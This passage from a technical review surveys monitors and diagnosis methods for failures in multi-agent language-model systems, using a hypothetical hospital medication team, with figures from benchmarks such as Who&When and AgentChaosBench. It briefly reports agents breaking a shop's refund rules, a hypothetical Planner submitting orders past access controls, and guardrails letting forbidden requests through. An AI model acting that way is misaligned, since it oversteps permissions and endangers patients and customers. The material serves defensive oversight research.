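The estimate of 235 interruptions a day is uncertain. With four false alarms in 169 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 6%, or about 60 to 590 interruptions a day. AgentForesight also misses almost a quarter of faulty runs, and catching more of them would mean many more false alarms. *Dream2Discern*, a later paper from the same group (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found on the same data that AgentForesight would have to flag 90% of clean runs to catch 95% of failures. The group's newer monitor, which predicts failure without naming a step, would have to flag 32%, or more than 3,000 a day. GPT-5.4 was no better than chance at telling failed runs from clean ones. Neither paper tested the strongest models now available,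 which might do better.

#### When the system acts on alarms by itself

The hospital could spare its staff by having the software respond to each alarm automatically, but that can ruin runs that were going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, used a small model that was very good at predicting failure (0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Whenever it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On question-answering tasks, this cut one agent's success rate by at least 25 percentage points and hardly affected another's. If p is the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r the share of those that it rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins, the success rate changes by

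pr − (1 − p)d

so intervention helps only if p > d / (r + d). It gave small gains on a household-robot simulation where agents failed most of the time anyway.

At the hospital p is just 2%, so a monitor can rescue few runs but could ruin many. Zhang and colleagues restarted the 163 failed test runs from the step the monitor had flagged, giving the agent the monitor's explanation. This rescued 66% of the runs with AgentForesight and 60% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At those rates, they would rescue 131 and 120 of the hospital's 200 failing runs. AgentForesight would therefore do more good than harm unless it ruined over half of the 235 clean runs it interrupts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro interrupts 4,234 clean runs, and ruining 3% of them would cancel the benefit. Some of the rescued runs might also have succeeded on a second attempt without the monitor's help. GPT-4.1, for example, rescued 44% of the runs,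 although it had flagged the right step in only 38%.

### PrefixGuard, a monitor without step labels

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk of failure after each step without using step labels or calling a language model every time. A language model works out once, in advance, how to extract the tool, arguments, result and status from each step of a trace. A program then counts the words in each step, and a small neural network with a memory of the earlier steps updates the risk estimate.

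The network learns only from whether each run failed. The designer picks a warning horizon H, and a prefix counts as risky if the run fails within the next H steps. Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold at a risk level that about 10% of a set of successful runs exceeded at some point.

Across four benchmarks, PrefixGuard caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs. With a longer horizon, it raises alarms earlier but can miss more failures. On a customer-service benchmark, it caught nearly all failures with a horizon of three steps, and the average warning was about a sixth of the run. With no limit on the horizon, the average warning grew to more than half the run, but the monitor caught only 88% of failures. It raised false alarms in 11–13% of successful runs on this benchmark, a rate that would produce well over 1,000 false alarms a day at the hospital.

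DeepSeek-V4-Pro did far worse than PrefixGuard on all four benchmarks, and no better than chance on one of them. The comparison is a little unfair, because both had to predict whether the run would fail within three steps, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had no examples from which to learn how long such runs usually last. Every task in the test also appeared in PrefixGuard's training data, so it may partly have learned which tasks tend to fail. Huang and colleagues haven't measured how well PrefixGuard works on new tasks or new agents.

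PrefixGuard needs little compute but gives only a risk estimate, so it might work best as a first filter, with a language model reading the runs it flags.

### Delay and cost

AgentForesight is often slightly late. Of its 125 alarms on failed runs, 50 came at the decisive step, 44 one step later, 28 later still and 3 too early. DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised an alarm at the decisive step and correctly named that step in 41% of failed runs, compared with 29% for AgentForesight. If alarms one step late also count, the two are about equal. By contrast, half of GPT-4.1's alarms on failed runs came before anything decisive had gone wrong.

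Whether a delay matters depends on what the next step does. If an alarm comes one step after the Reader's summary, the Planner has already made its proposal, but nothing has left the system. But if the Orderer submits an order for the wrong patient, the order is already live even if the alarm is immediate.

The runs in the test data averaged 11.5 steps, so 10,000 runs a day would need about 115,000 calls. At the prices Zhang and colleagues used, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would cost around $340 a day, which a hospital could afford. The delay is a bigger problem. If every step waits for a verdict, DeepSeek-V4-Pro adds about five minutes to each run and AgentForesight about 12 seconds. The hospital could shorten the delay by letting the first three agents work without waiting and holding only the Orderer until the verdicts are in. AgentForesight has no fee per call, but a day's calls would take 33 hours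 on one high-end graphics card, so the hospital would have to buy a second card or process several calls at once.

### Errors that show only later

Whether an error is decisive often depends on what happens afterwards. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs for *TRAJDEBUG*. They found 381 errors, or 7.6 per run, but only one in each run was critical. The agents later repaired 62% of the others. A monitor that raised an alarm at every error would mostly interrupt agents that were about to fix the problem themselves, but waiting to see whether they do would delay the alarm for the critical error. The same opening steps can lead to success in one run and failure in the next, so no monitor could always identify decisive errors as they happen.

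The dropped allergy is different because the monitor doesn't need to see what happens next. A language model can compare the summary with the record and raise the alarm at once, as long as the trace includes the record the Reader opened.

### Labels made by language models

For the natural failures, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 five times to propose the decisive step and three more times to check each proposal. They accepted a label if at least two of the three checks confirmed that the step existed, contained a real error, caused the failure and was the earliest to do so. All the requests went to the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that the label is right. GPT-5.4 also had the correct answer, which an online monitor never has.

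Different models often disagree. *ReCast* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 label 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766 runs, and two of the three agreed on another 346. People reviewed the remaining 384, about a quarter. Human annotators don't always agree either. In Qi and colleagues' benchmark, annotators' agreement on the critical step, corrected for chance, was 0.91 for customer-service runs but 0.67 for long coding runs.

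*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as real ambiguity in the runs, not noise. One of AgentForesight's "mistakes" supports this. A manager agent answered "Yes" to a factual question without looking anything up, then repeated the answer in the next step. The label marks the repetition as the mistake, while AgentForesight flagged the first "Yes", which seems at least as reasonable. AgentForesight was off by one step in 21 of the 28 failed runs where it named the wrong step. Exact-step scores therefore understate how useful its alarms are, since a pharmacist who looks one step too early will still find the problem.

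### Trained on failure, not on harm

Zhang and colleagues call a run "safe" if it completes its task without a decisive error, so AgentForesight was trained to predict wrong answers rather than injuries. A dangerous order that matches the expected answer would count as a success. Huang and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in customer-service runs. In 21 of 265 successful runs, the agent had broken one of the shop's rules, such as where a refund may go, and in five of those the software had allowed it.

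A monitor can be good at recognising harmful behaviour without being equally good at recognising failed tasks. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) collected runs in which coding agents behave harmfully, and *Dream2Discern* tested monitors on both these runs and failed tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.96 on harmful runs but only 0.71 on failed tasks, where 0.5 is chance. AgentForesight scored higher than Claude on failed tasks (about 0.84) but well below it on harmful runs (about 0.83). To train a monitor to recognise dangerous orders, the hospital would need pharmacists to label past runs by whether the order could have injured the patient.

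## Diagnosing with a model of the system or with many runs

Two language models that read the same trace may name different agents as faulty. Long before language models existed, engineers had two other ways to find a faulty component. One starts from a description of how each component should behave and deduces which components, if faulty, could have produced the observed result. The other compares many failed and successful runs to find actions that are much more common in the failures.

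### Reasoning from correct behaviour

Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, defines a system as a list of components and a system description, which is a set of logical sentences about how the components normally behave. For the medication team, the description could contain three rules:

- If the Reader works normally, its summary lists every allergy in the record.
- If the Planner works normally, it proposes no drug that conflicts with an allergy in the summary.
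- If the Checker works normally, it passes no drug that conflicts with an allergy in the summary.

The observation is what actually happened. In the central case, the record lists a penicillin allergy, the Planner proposed amoxicillin and the Checker approved it. Suppose nobody has looked at the summary yet.

A conflict is a set of components that cannot all have worked normally, given the description and the observation. If the Reader and the Planner had both worked normally, the summary would have listed the allergy and the Planner would have chosen another drug. {Reader, Planner} is therefore a conflict, and so is {Reader, Checker}, for the same reason. {Planner, Checker} is not a conflict, because both could have worked normally if the summary they received omitted the allergy.

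A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would remove the contradiction. Reiter writes AB(c) for "component c is abnormal" and ¬AB(c) for "component c is normal". If SD is the system description and OBS the observation, a diagnosis is a minimal set Δ for which

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c in Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) : c not in Δ}

contains no contradiction. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that include at least one member of every conflict. Here they are {Reader} and {Planner, Checker}. The set {Reader, Planner} would also remove the contradiction, but it isn't minimal because the Reader alone is enough.

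The number of possible sets of faulty components doubles with each added component, from 16 for four components to about a million for 20. Reiter's algorithm therefore tries single faults first, then pairs, and can stop when larger combinations become too unlikely to matter.

### Ranking the diagnoses

De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, developed a similar method independently and added probabilities. If components fail independently, the probability of a combination of faults is the product of p for each faulty component and 1 − p for each working one. Suppose the fault probabilities are 0.02 for the Reader, 0.01 for the Planner and 0.01 for the Checker (illustrative figures). Then:

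- {Reader}: 0.02 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0196
- {Planner, Checker}: 0.98 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000098

A fault in the Reader alone is 200 times as likely as faults in both the Planner and the Checker, and accounts for 97.5% of the total probability of the combinations that fit the observation. {Reader, Planner} accounts for 1% and {Planner, Checker} for 0.5%. A minimal diagnosis such as {Planner, Checker} can therefore be less likely than a combination that includes an unnecessary fault, such as {Reader, Planner}.

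The factor of 200 depends heavily on the Planner and the Checker failing independently, which is doubtful if they run on the same model. If the Checker misses half of the conflicts that the Planner has missed, though its overall fault probability is still 0.01, the probability of both failing is 0.005 instead of 0.0001. The Reader is then only four times as likely to be at fault as the other two are to have both failed. De Kleer and Williams note that their method could handle dependent faults, but only with a great deal of data.

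They also worked out how to choose the next measurement. The uncertainty about the fault is the entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each remaining combination. Entropy is highest when all the combinations are equally likely, and the best measurement is the one expected to reduce it most. Here an obvious choice is to read the summary. If the allergy is missing, the Reader is at fault, and if it is there, the Planner and the Checker are both at fault.

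De Kleer and Williams suggest stopping once one combination reaches a probability of about 0.9, or a higher threshold if a wrong diagnosis would do serious harm. They had electronic circuits in mind, where measurements take a lot of work. A monitor can look up a recorded summary with almost no work, so there is little reason to stop at 97.5%.

### Diagnosing a team

*Model-Based Diagnosis of Multi-Agent Systems* (Kalech and Natan, 2022) surveys twenty years of attempts to apply this approach to teams of agents. It classifies the methods by whether they diagnose faults in plans or in coordination, whether one agent does the diagnosis or several share it, and whether they use a single observation or behaviour over time.

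#### Coordination faults

Suppose one robot sends another a message, but the receiver's radio is broken. A diagnoser that doesn't know about the message can't tell that the receiver should have reacted to it. Kalech and Kaminka (2005), in *Towards Model-Based Diagnosis of Coordination Failures*, avoid this problem by describing only which pairs of the agents' actions must happen at the same time and which must not.

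One of their teams has two scouts searching for a casualty and a paramedic. Both scouts must be searching or both must be waiting, and the paramedic must join them exactly when they wait. Suppose the first scout finds the casualty and waits, and the paramedic joins, but the second scout misses the message and keeps searching. The second scout's action conflicts with the first scout's and the paramedic's. By the same logic as in the hospital example, the minimal diagnoses are {second scout} and {first scout, paramedic}. A rule linking each robot's sensors to its actions then points to the second scout's radio.

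Covering every conflict isn't always enough. In a six-agent example from Kalech and Kaminka, two agents covered all the conflicts, but changing only their actions could not have restored coordination. A stricter version of the method accepts a diagnosis only if different actions by the suspects would satisfy every rule. Both versions are NP-hard, so no known method stays fast for all large teams. In the dissertation *Diagnosing Coordination Faults in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kalech (2007) reduced the work by sending only relevant information and diagnosing a few agents that represent the rest.

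Kalech and Kaminka count a message lost in transit as a fault in the receiver. This would be a poor choice for a team of language-model agents, because it could lead engineers to rewrite the Planner's prompt when the fault is in the network.

#### When no agent sees everything

A single model of a large system may be impossible to build. In *A Protocol for Multi-Agent Diagnosis with Spatially Distributed Knowledge*, Roos, ten Teije and Witteveen (2003) instead give each diagnosing agent a model of one subsystem. The agents make local diagnoses and then combine them, allowing for inputs from other subsystems that may be wrong.

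For example, the company that runs the pharmacy's software may not share its internal logs with the hospital. The company's diagnoser could establish that the software handled the amoxicillin order correctly, but the hospital's diagnoser would have to determine whether the order itself was right. *Privacy-aware Distributed Diagnosis of Multi-Agent Plans* (2022) goes further, with algorithms that identify faulty agents without any agent revealing its plan to the others.

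*Diagnosis of Multi-Robot Coordination Failures* points out that the approach of Roos and colleagues, which splits up the diagnosis among agents, excludes coordination faults because it assumes that the agents' knowledge never conflicts.

#### Primary and secondary diagnosis

The components can also be steps in a plan instead of agents. *Diagnosis of Single and Multi-Agent Plans*, by Witteveen, Roos and colleagues, treats the plan as the system to be diagnosed and uses partial observations of its execution to identify which steps failed.

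*Primary and secondary diagnosis of multi-agent plan execution* (De Jonge, Roos and Witteveen, 2008) distinguishes a primary diagnosis, which identifies the actions that went wrong, from a secondary diagnosis, which identifies their underlying causes. The term "secondary" can be misleading, because it refers to the cause of a failure and not to a knock-on failure.

Suppose three of the Checker's lookups in the interaction database fail in one afternoon. The primary diagnosis is that these three lookups failed, and the secondary diagnosis may be that a single database outage caused all three failures. Suppose also, for illustration, that each lookup fails independently with a probability of 0.01 and that the database is down on one afternoon in a thousand. Three particular lookups would all fail independently only once in a million times, so an outage is a far better explanation. The hospital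 can use the primary diagnosis to decide which orders to check again and the secondary diagnosis to decide what to repair.

A diagnosis can also predict what will happen next. If the database is down, for instance, the fourth lookup should fail too, so the monitor can soon check the diagnosis. *Models and Methods for Plan Diagnosis* (2009) recommends considering the diagnoses that make the strongest predictions about later observations. These diagnoses are also easier to compute than the ones with the fewest faults.

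### Language-model agents have no full specification

All of these methods need rules for correct behaviour, and de Kleer and Williams assume that the rules are right. That is reasonable for an electronic multiplier, which has one correct output for each pair of inputs. But the Planner may have several acceptable drugs to choose from, and nobody can write down every proposal that a good Planner would make. A rule that the summary must list every allergy is easy to write, but "everything relevant to treatment" is much harder to define precisely enough for a program to check.

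If the description leaves out an agent, the method can miss that agent's faults. In the central case, if no rule covers the Reader, the method finds no fault, because the Planner and the Checker may have received a summary without the allergy, which would be consistent with the remaining rules. Trying to fix this with a rule that is too strict can make the method blame the wrong agent. Suppose the designers add a rule that a normal Planner never proposes a drug to which the *record* lists an allergy. The method will then identify the Planner as faulty, although it did nothing wrong.

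The list of components causes a similar problem. Reiter's theory needs a complete list in advance, which is hard to provide if an orchestrator creates new agents during the run. Even with a fixed team, designers may forget to list the software between the agents. Suppose the Reader's summary lists the allergy, but the harness cuts off that line before the text reaches the Planner and the Checker. If the only listed components are the three agents, the diagnosis is {Planner, Checker}, even though both worked correctly. *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting* (Hamscher and Davis, 1987) warned that programs couldn't diagnose kinds of failure they didn't cover.

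De Kleer and Williams also exclude components that spontaneously change their behaviour, as language models do between attempts. So if an engineer reruns the Planner and gets a sensible proposal, that doesn't show the Planner worked properly the first time.

#### Modelling only the hand-offs and permissions

Some parts of an agent team have exact specifications. A message should arrive as the sender wrote it, and an agent should use only the tools it has permission to use. A program can check these rules without a definition of a good prescription. The components in a model based on these rules include the network, the harness, the tool connectors and the access controls.

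| Observation | Rule it contradicts | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The summary's hash changed between sending and receipt | A normal network delivers messages unchanged | {network} |
| The received summary lists the allergy, but the text sent to the Planner's model doesn't | A normal harness includes the whole message | {harness} |
| The database timed out, but the Checker received "no interactions" | A normal connector reports timeouts as errors | {connector} |
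| The Planner submitted an order directly to the pharmacy | Normal access controls let only the Orderer submit | {access controls} |

Each contradiction involves a single component, so the monitor doesn't need fault probabilities. In the last row, the access controls are at fault for letting the order through, but the Planner may also have been wrong to try. The monitor can't determine that from a model that covers only permissions.

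The dropped allergy breaks none of these rules, because every message arrives intact. Catching it requires a separate rule about the allergy field, but the designers can leave the rest of the agents' behaviour unspecified. If an order is wrong but no rule was broken, the fault probably lies in an agent's judgment or in something the designers didn't model. Comparing runs may then narrow down the cause.

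### Comparing failed and successful runs

Spectrum-based fault localisation compares failed and successful runs, so it doesn't need a description of correct behaviour. It comes from software testing, where a program's spectrum is the record of which parts of its code ran in each test. Code that runs in many failed tests and few successful ones is suspicious. For agents, the same calculation applies to actions instead of code.

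One common measure is the Ochiai score:

score = f / √(F × (f + s))

F is the number of failed runs, f the number of failed runs that contain the action, and s the number of successful runs that contain it. Suppose the hospital has 10 failed and 90 successful runs (all figures illustrative):

| Action | Failed runs | Successful runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Reader skips the allergy page | 8 | 2 | 8 / √(10 × 10) | 0.80 |
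| The Planner proposes a drug | 10 | 90 | 10 / √(10 × 100) | 0.32 |
| The Reader opens another patient's record | 1 | 0 | 1 / √(10 × 1) | 0.32 |
| The pharmacist puts the order on hold | 10 | 0 | 10 / √(10 × 10) | 1.00 |

The first two rows show why the method works. The Planner proposes a drug in every run, so that action scores low even though it appears in every failure, while skipping the allergy page scores high.

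The score is less helpful in the other two rows. Opening the wrong patient's record is a serious fault, but it scores no higher than an action that appears everywhere because it happened only once. The pharmacist's hold gets the top score even though it is a response to the error. The score measures association, so someone still has to check the order of events to separate causes from consequences.

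The method also counts only what the trace records as an action. A program can count an omission only if the trace records it in some form, such as "wrote a summary without opening the allergy page".

### FAMAS

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to language-model agents in a system called FAMAS. When a run fails, FAMAS repeats the task 20 times. A language model converts each log into records of which agent did what and with what result, then groups records that mean the same thing. FAMAS diagnoses the failure from statistics on all the runs, though the diagnosis still depends on how the model grouped the records.

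In one failed run, the agents had to find the volume of a fish bag given in a University of Leicester paper. The web agent's search description was inaccurate at step 3, and a retry at step 21 was no better. A language model given only this run identified a later step as the fault, where the words "Error" and "file not found" appeared. Across repeated runs of the task, similar searches recurred in the failed runs, while the successful runs used a better search.

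FAMAS starts from a formula similar to Ochiai, then adjusts it for how often the agent performs the action and how often the action recurs within a run. Ge and colleagues tested it on the 184 failures in Who&When and compared it with GPT-4o, which they prompted in three ways. The GPT-4o row shows the best of the three results in each column when the model was given the correct answer to the task.

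| Method | Correct agent | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| FAMAS | 58% | 29% |
| FAMAS with the plain Ochiai score | 54% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 20% |
| Random choice | 24% | 14% |

FAMAS's lead comes from the 58 runs of Magentic-One, where it found the right action 41% of the time and GPT-4o at most 9%. On the other 126 runs, which were much shorter, GPT-4o did slightly better than FAMAS, at 26% against 24%. FAMAS may also have had an easier target, since one of its grouped actions can cover several steps, such as both of the poor searches. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how FAMAS compares with current models.

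The adjustment for repetition is very large. If an action occurs n times in the failed run, FAMAS multiplies its score by

1 + log n / log(1/λ)

where λ is 0.9. An action that occurs twice therefore gets 7.6 times the score, before a much smaller reduction for repetition across the runs. This suits agents that keep retrying a bad search. Without the adjustments for repetition, FAMAS found the right action in 43 failures instead of 54. In the medication team, however, the Reader writes one summary, while the Planner and the Checker may go through several harmless revisions. FAMAS could easily rank those revisions above the summary that caused the error.

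#### The number of replays

With fewer replays, FAMAS still found most of the faults that it found with 20:

| Replays | Correct agent (of 184) | Correct action (of 184) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.6 | 46.0 |
| 10 | 101.4 | 47.6 |
| 15 | 104.6 | 50.8 |
| 20 | 106 | 54 |

The first three rows are averages over five random selections of replays. The results were still improving at 20 replays, so more might help.

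FAMAS took 105 minutes on average to reach a diagnosis, about 38 for the short runs and 248 for Magentic-One. It spent almost all of that time repeating the task and processing the logs. At the hospital, its diagnosis would have come too late to stop the order, because the pharmacist would have dispatched it long before.

The hospital would also need to run the replays on a copy of the pharmacy system, or the Orderer could submit 20 more real orders for amoxicillin. Somebody also has to decide which replays succeeded. The Who&When dataset includes correct answers, but at the hospital a pharmacist might have to judge each of the 20 prescriptions.

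#### The first occurrence of a rare fault

More computing power could shorten the wait, but it wouldn't make a rare fault more likely to recur in the replays. Suppose the Reader drops an allergy at random in 1 of 1,000 runs. The chance that it happens again in 20 replays is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. Usually all 20 replays will succeed, which leaves one failed run among 21. Any action that occurs only in that run then gets an Ochiai score of 1 / √(1 × 1) = 1, so the incomplete summary scores the same as a harmless extra database lookup that also occurs only in that run.

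The opposite problem arises if the fault happens every time. If a patient's record is so long that the allergy never fits into the 200-word summary, all 21 runs fail. With no successful runs to compare, s is 0 and the Ochiai score reduces to √(f / F), which only measures how common an action is. Every step the agents always take scores 1, even if it is harmless. Replays are most informative when the fault recurs in some runs but not others.

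The hospital could compare past runs instead of replays, but this becomes useful only after several failures have accumulated. Because those runs involve different patients, the comparison can also flag harmless actions. For example, if long records are more common among the failures, any action that the Reader takes only with long records will look suspicious. Engineers can test a suspicious action by changing it and rerunning the task. If skipping the allergy page turns out to be the cause, they can write a rule that catches it the next time, before the Planner reads the summary.

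## Diagnosing a single run

When the hospital discovers one dangerous order, it may have only a single trace, with no description of how a good Planner behaves and no time for 20 replays. Since 2025, researchers have built many tools that take a single failed run and identify the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction could have prevented the failure.

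### Who&When

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, which is still the usual test for these tools. It contains 184 failed runs. In 126 of them, a program had assembled a new team of agents for each question, and these runs last at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team, and last up to 130 steps. Results on the two groups differ so much that an average would mislead. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

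Zhang, Yin and colleagues then had GPT-4o diagnose the runs in three ways: reading the whole trace at once, reading step by step and stopping at the first step that seemed wrong, and repeatedly halving the trace, keeping the half it judged to contain the mistake. Halving needs only seven decisions for a trace of 128 steps, but one wrong decision excludes the mistake from the rest of the search. Halving can also separate the evidence, for example if the patient's record is in one half and the Reader's summary is in the other.

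These are the results when GPT-4o didn't know the correct answer to the task:

| Method | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| Step by step | 26% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| Halving | 30% | 17% | 36% | 7% |
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |

Reading the whole trace worked best for finding the agent at fault, probably because the model could compare all the agents before deciding. Reading step by step was better for finding the step in the Magentic-One runs, but used about five times as many tokens. On the generated teams, a random guess found the right step more often than any of the methods did. On the longest Magentic-One runs, all three methods had close to zero accuracy.

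### Proposing a fault and checking it

A model that has to identify the faulty step in one attempt can settle on whichever step looks worst. *RAFFLES* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a Judge that proposes a fault and explains it, and Evaluators that assess both the proposal and the explanation. The Judge then tries again. In the medication example, the Judge might first propose that the fault lies with the Planner, which proposed the penicillin. An Evaluator that checked the Planner's input would find no allergy there, and the Judge could then propose the Reader. RAFFLES found the right step in over 50% of the runs by generated teams and over 20% of the Magentic-One runs.

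In *EAGER*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026) object that the Evaluators add another layer of judgment without making the judgments more stable. They prefer to compare a new run with the same system's past failures, because failures tend to recur. In one of the three systems they examined, two types of mistake accounted for 95% of the failures.

TrajDebug, built by Qi and colleagues, tests each proposed error more strictly. The model must quote both the wrong statement and the text it contradicts. It then checks whether the agents later corrected the error and whether the error affected the outcome. An error remains a candidate if it was never corrected and affected the outcome, or if correcting it took more than half of the run. A final call to the model chooses among the candidates.

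The quotation rule should prevent many invented errors, but when an allergy is left out, there is no wrong statement to quote unless the Reader writes "no known allergies".

### Following dependencies backwards

A trace lists steps in chronological order, but each step depends only on the earlier steps whose output it used. A dependency graph links each step to those earlier steps. In the medication example, the links lead back from the amoxicillin order to the Checker's approval, the Planner's proposal, the Reader's summary and the patient's record. At each step, the tool can check whether the output is wrong given the input. The Planner's proposal fits its input, but the summary doesn't fit the record, so the fault is in the Reader's step. The tool can ignore any step that these links don't reach.

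*CoLFA* (2026) uses hand-offs to select and group related steps, so that the model can compare them side by side. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) infers the links between steps from a language model's attention, the weights that determine how much each word draws on earlier ones. The method gives every step an error score, then passes the scores of later steps back to their likely sources. It learns from failed runs in which no one has labelled the faulty step.

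*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentScope, which checks a graph of the run for ten types of failure, such as an action that doesn't match its stated purpose. It took about 25 seconds on a four-step run and 12.5 minutes on a 120-step run. The pharmacist would have dispatched the order before the longer check finished.

### Scoring steps without writing a diagnosis

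A language model computes a lot about a text before it writes a single word in reply. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MASPrism*, use two of these quantities, attention and surprise. The surprise at a word x is

−log P(x | all the words before it)

so a word that the model considered unlikely gets a high score. MASPrism averages the scores over each step.

A failure usually becomes visible at a surprising step, for example in an error message, but the original mistake often looked normal at the time. MASPrism therefore uses attention to find the earlier steps that the surprising ones draw on most. In a preliminary test on the Magentic-One runs that fitted into memory, the decisive step was among the five most surprising steps in 27% of cases, and among the five earlier steps that received the most attention from those surprising steps in 65%.

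The complete MASPrism method reads each trace twice. On the first reading, the model gets only the beginning of every step and selects likely symptoms and sources. On the second, it gets the selected steps in full and ranks the sources. This took 2.66 seconds per Magentic-One trace with a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 17.82 seconds for a method that writes out its reasoning. MASPrism ranked the right step first in 28% of the runs.

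The output is a ranked list that links symptoms to sources but doesn't explain what went wrong. The central case may also have no symptom to start from, because the order for amoxicillin fits the summary.

### Replaying the run with one step changed

The most direct way to test whether a step was decisive is to correct it and see whether the run then succeeds. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to produce labelled training data. A language model that knew the correct answer proposed a small correction to the first step, and the agents repeated the rest of the run. If they still failed, the model moved on to the next step. The decisive error was the first step whose correction led to success.

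They also inserted errors into successful runs, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues did for AgentForesight. They used the two methods to produce over 2,000 labelled runs, then trained a small model, AgenTracer-8B, on them. The model diagnoses a new run by reading its trace, without replaying it.

The labels from corrected runs may be biased towards early steps, because a rerun can succeed by luck. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of reruns succeed even with a useless correction. If the decisive error is at step 11, the chance that an earlier step gets the label is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A model with access to the answer may also include part of it in a correction, although it was told not to reveal the full solution.

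*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the same agent redo a step and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts, instead of relying on one rerun. If, for illustration, 19 of 20 continuations from the original summary end in an order for penicillin, but only 2 of 20 do when the Reader writes a new summary, then the summary accounts for a shift of 85 percentage points.

Neither redoing a step nor FAMAS's replays can expose a fault that happens every time, such as a 200-word limit that always cuts the mention of the allergy. An outside correction that restores the mention would still reveal the fault.

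### The best results of 2026

The table shows how often each method found the exact decisive step in Who&When without access to the correct answer. Both Claude models read the whole trace at once.

| Method | Generated teams | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer-8B, tested by Zhang, Wang and colleagues | 37% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, tested by Zhang, Wang and colleagues | 39% | 19% |
| AgentScope with DeepSeek-V3.2, tested by Bi and colleagues | 37% | 26% |
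| TrajDebug, tested by Qi and colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, tested by Qi and colleagues | 47% | 28% |

RAFFLES scores highest on the generated teams, at over 50%. On the Magentic-One runs, MASPrism and a single prompt to Claude Opus 4.6 tie for first with 16 of 58 runs each. TrajDebug found 13, so the differences are small. These models are several releases old, and newer ones would probably do better.

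AgentScope's headline figure of 78% on the generated teams counts an answer as correct if it is within three steps of the right one. These runs average about nine steps, and in a nine-step run a guess of step 5 counts as correct if the right answer is any step from 2 to 8. With GPT-5.1, reading the whole trace at once scored higher on this measure (79%) than AgentScope (64%).

The labels also limit what any of these scores can show. A tool that correctly identified the content-filter crashes in the Magentic-One runs would lose points, because the annotators blamed agents for them.

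Who&When Pro, a larger successor, avoids this problem by inserting one error into each of a set of successful runs, which produced 12,326 failed runs according to *ReCast*. But inserted errors can leave other clues to their location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in the runs of one text-game agent, no reasoning appears after the inserted error, so a program that picks the last step with reasoning is right 99.7% of the time. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports how much a method improves on guessing from position alone.

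### AgentChaosBench

Who&When mostly covers agents' own mistakes. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can diagnose faults in the surrounding software. Its benchmark, AgentChaosBench, has five systems with three to five agents each. The systems write database queries, books, social media posts and web pages, and assess job candidates. All the agents run on Qwen3.5-9B.

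Zhang, Li and colleagues inserted ten types of fault into tool calls, model inputs, hand-offs and guardrails (checks that block forbidden requests). They ran each of five systems on five inputs, once without a fault and once with each of the ten. This gave 275 traces, of which 250 were faulty. They removed every marker of the inserted fault and checked that its effect was still visible compared with the clean run.

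They then asked five models to rank the likely faults: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3-14B and the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best, ranking the right fault first in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% for random guessing. In the 225 runs where the fault had a specific location, it named the right component in 31% and both the right fault and the right component in 22%.

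The next table shows how many times out of 25 the right fault was among a model's first three guesses:

| Fault | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | 24 | 25 |
| Hand-off times out | 23 | 20 |
| Tool responds slowly | 11 | 9 |
| Task goes to the wrong agent | 10 | 3 |
| Hand-off is slow | 7 | 13 |
| Tool's output has been altered | 4 | 5 |
| Call goes to the wrong tool | 3 | 5 |
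| Agent repeats the same call | 2 | 6 |
| Guardrail lets a forbidden request through | 1 | 1 |
| Oversized response fills the model's context | 0 | 1 |

The models almost always found faults that produce an explicit error message, but they missed many other obvious faults. Each of the 25 runs with repeated calls contains at least three identical calls, and the traces included the count, yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro listed this fault among its guesses only twice. A rule that counts identical calls would catch all 25, though it might also flag harmless repetition. Zhang, Li and colleagues left rule-based detectors to future work, so their results show only that these models are poor at the task, which may not itself be hard.

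The two models in the table raised few false alarms. Of the 25 clean runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro classified 22 as clean and Qwen3-14B 24, but the smallest model classified only one as clean.

#### Adding a matching clean run

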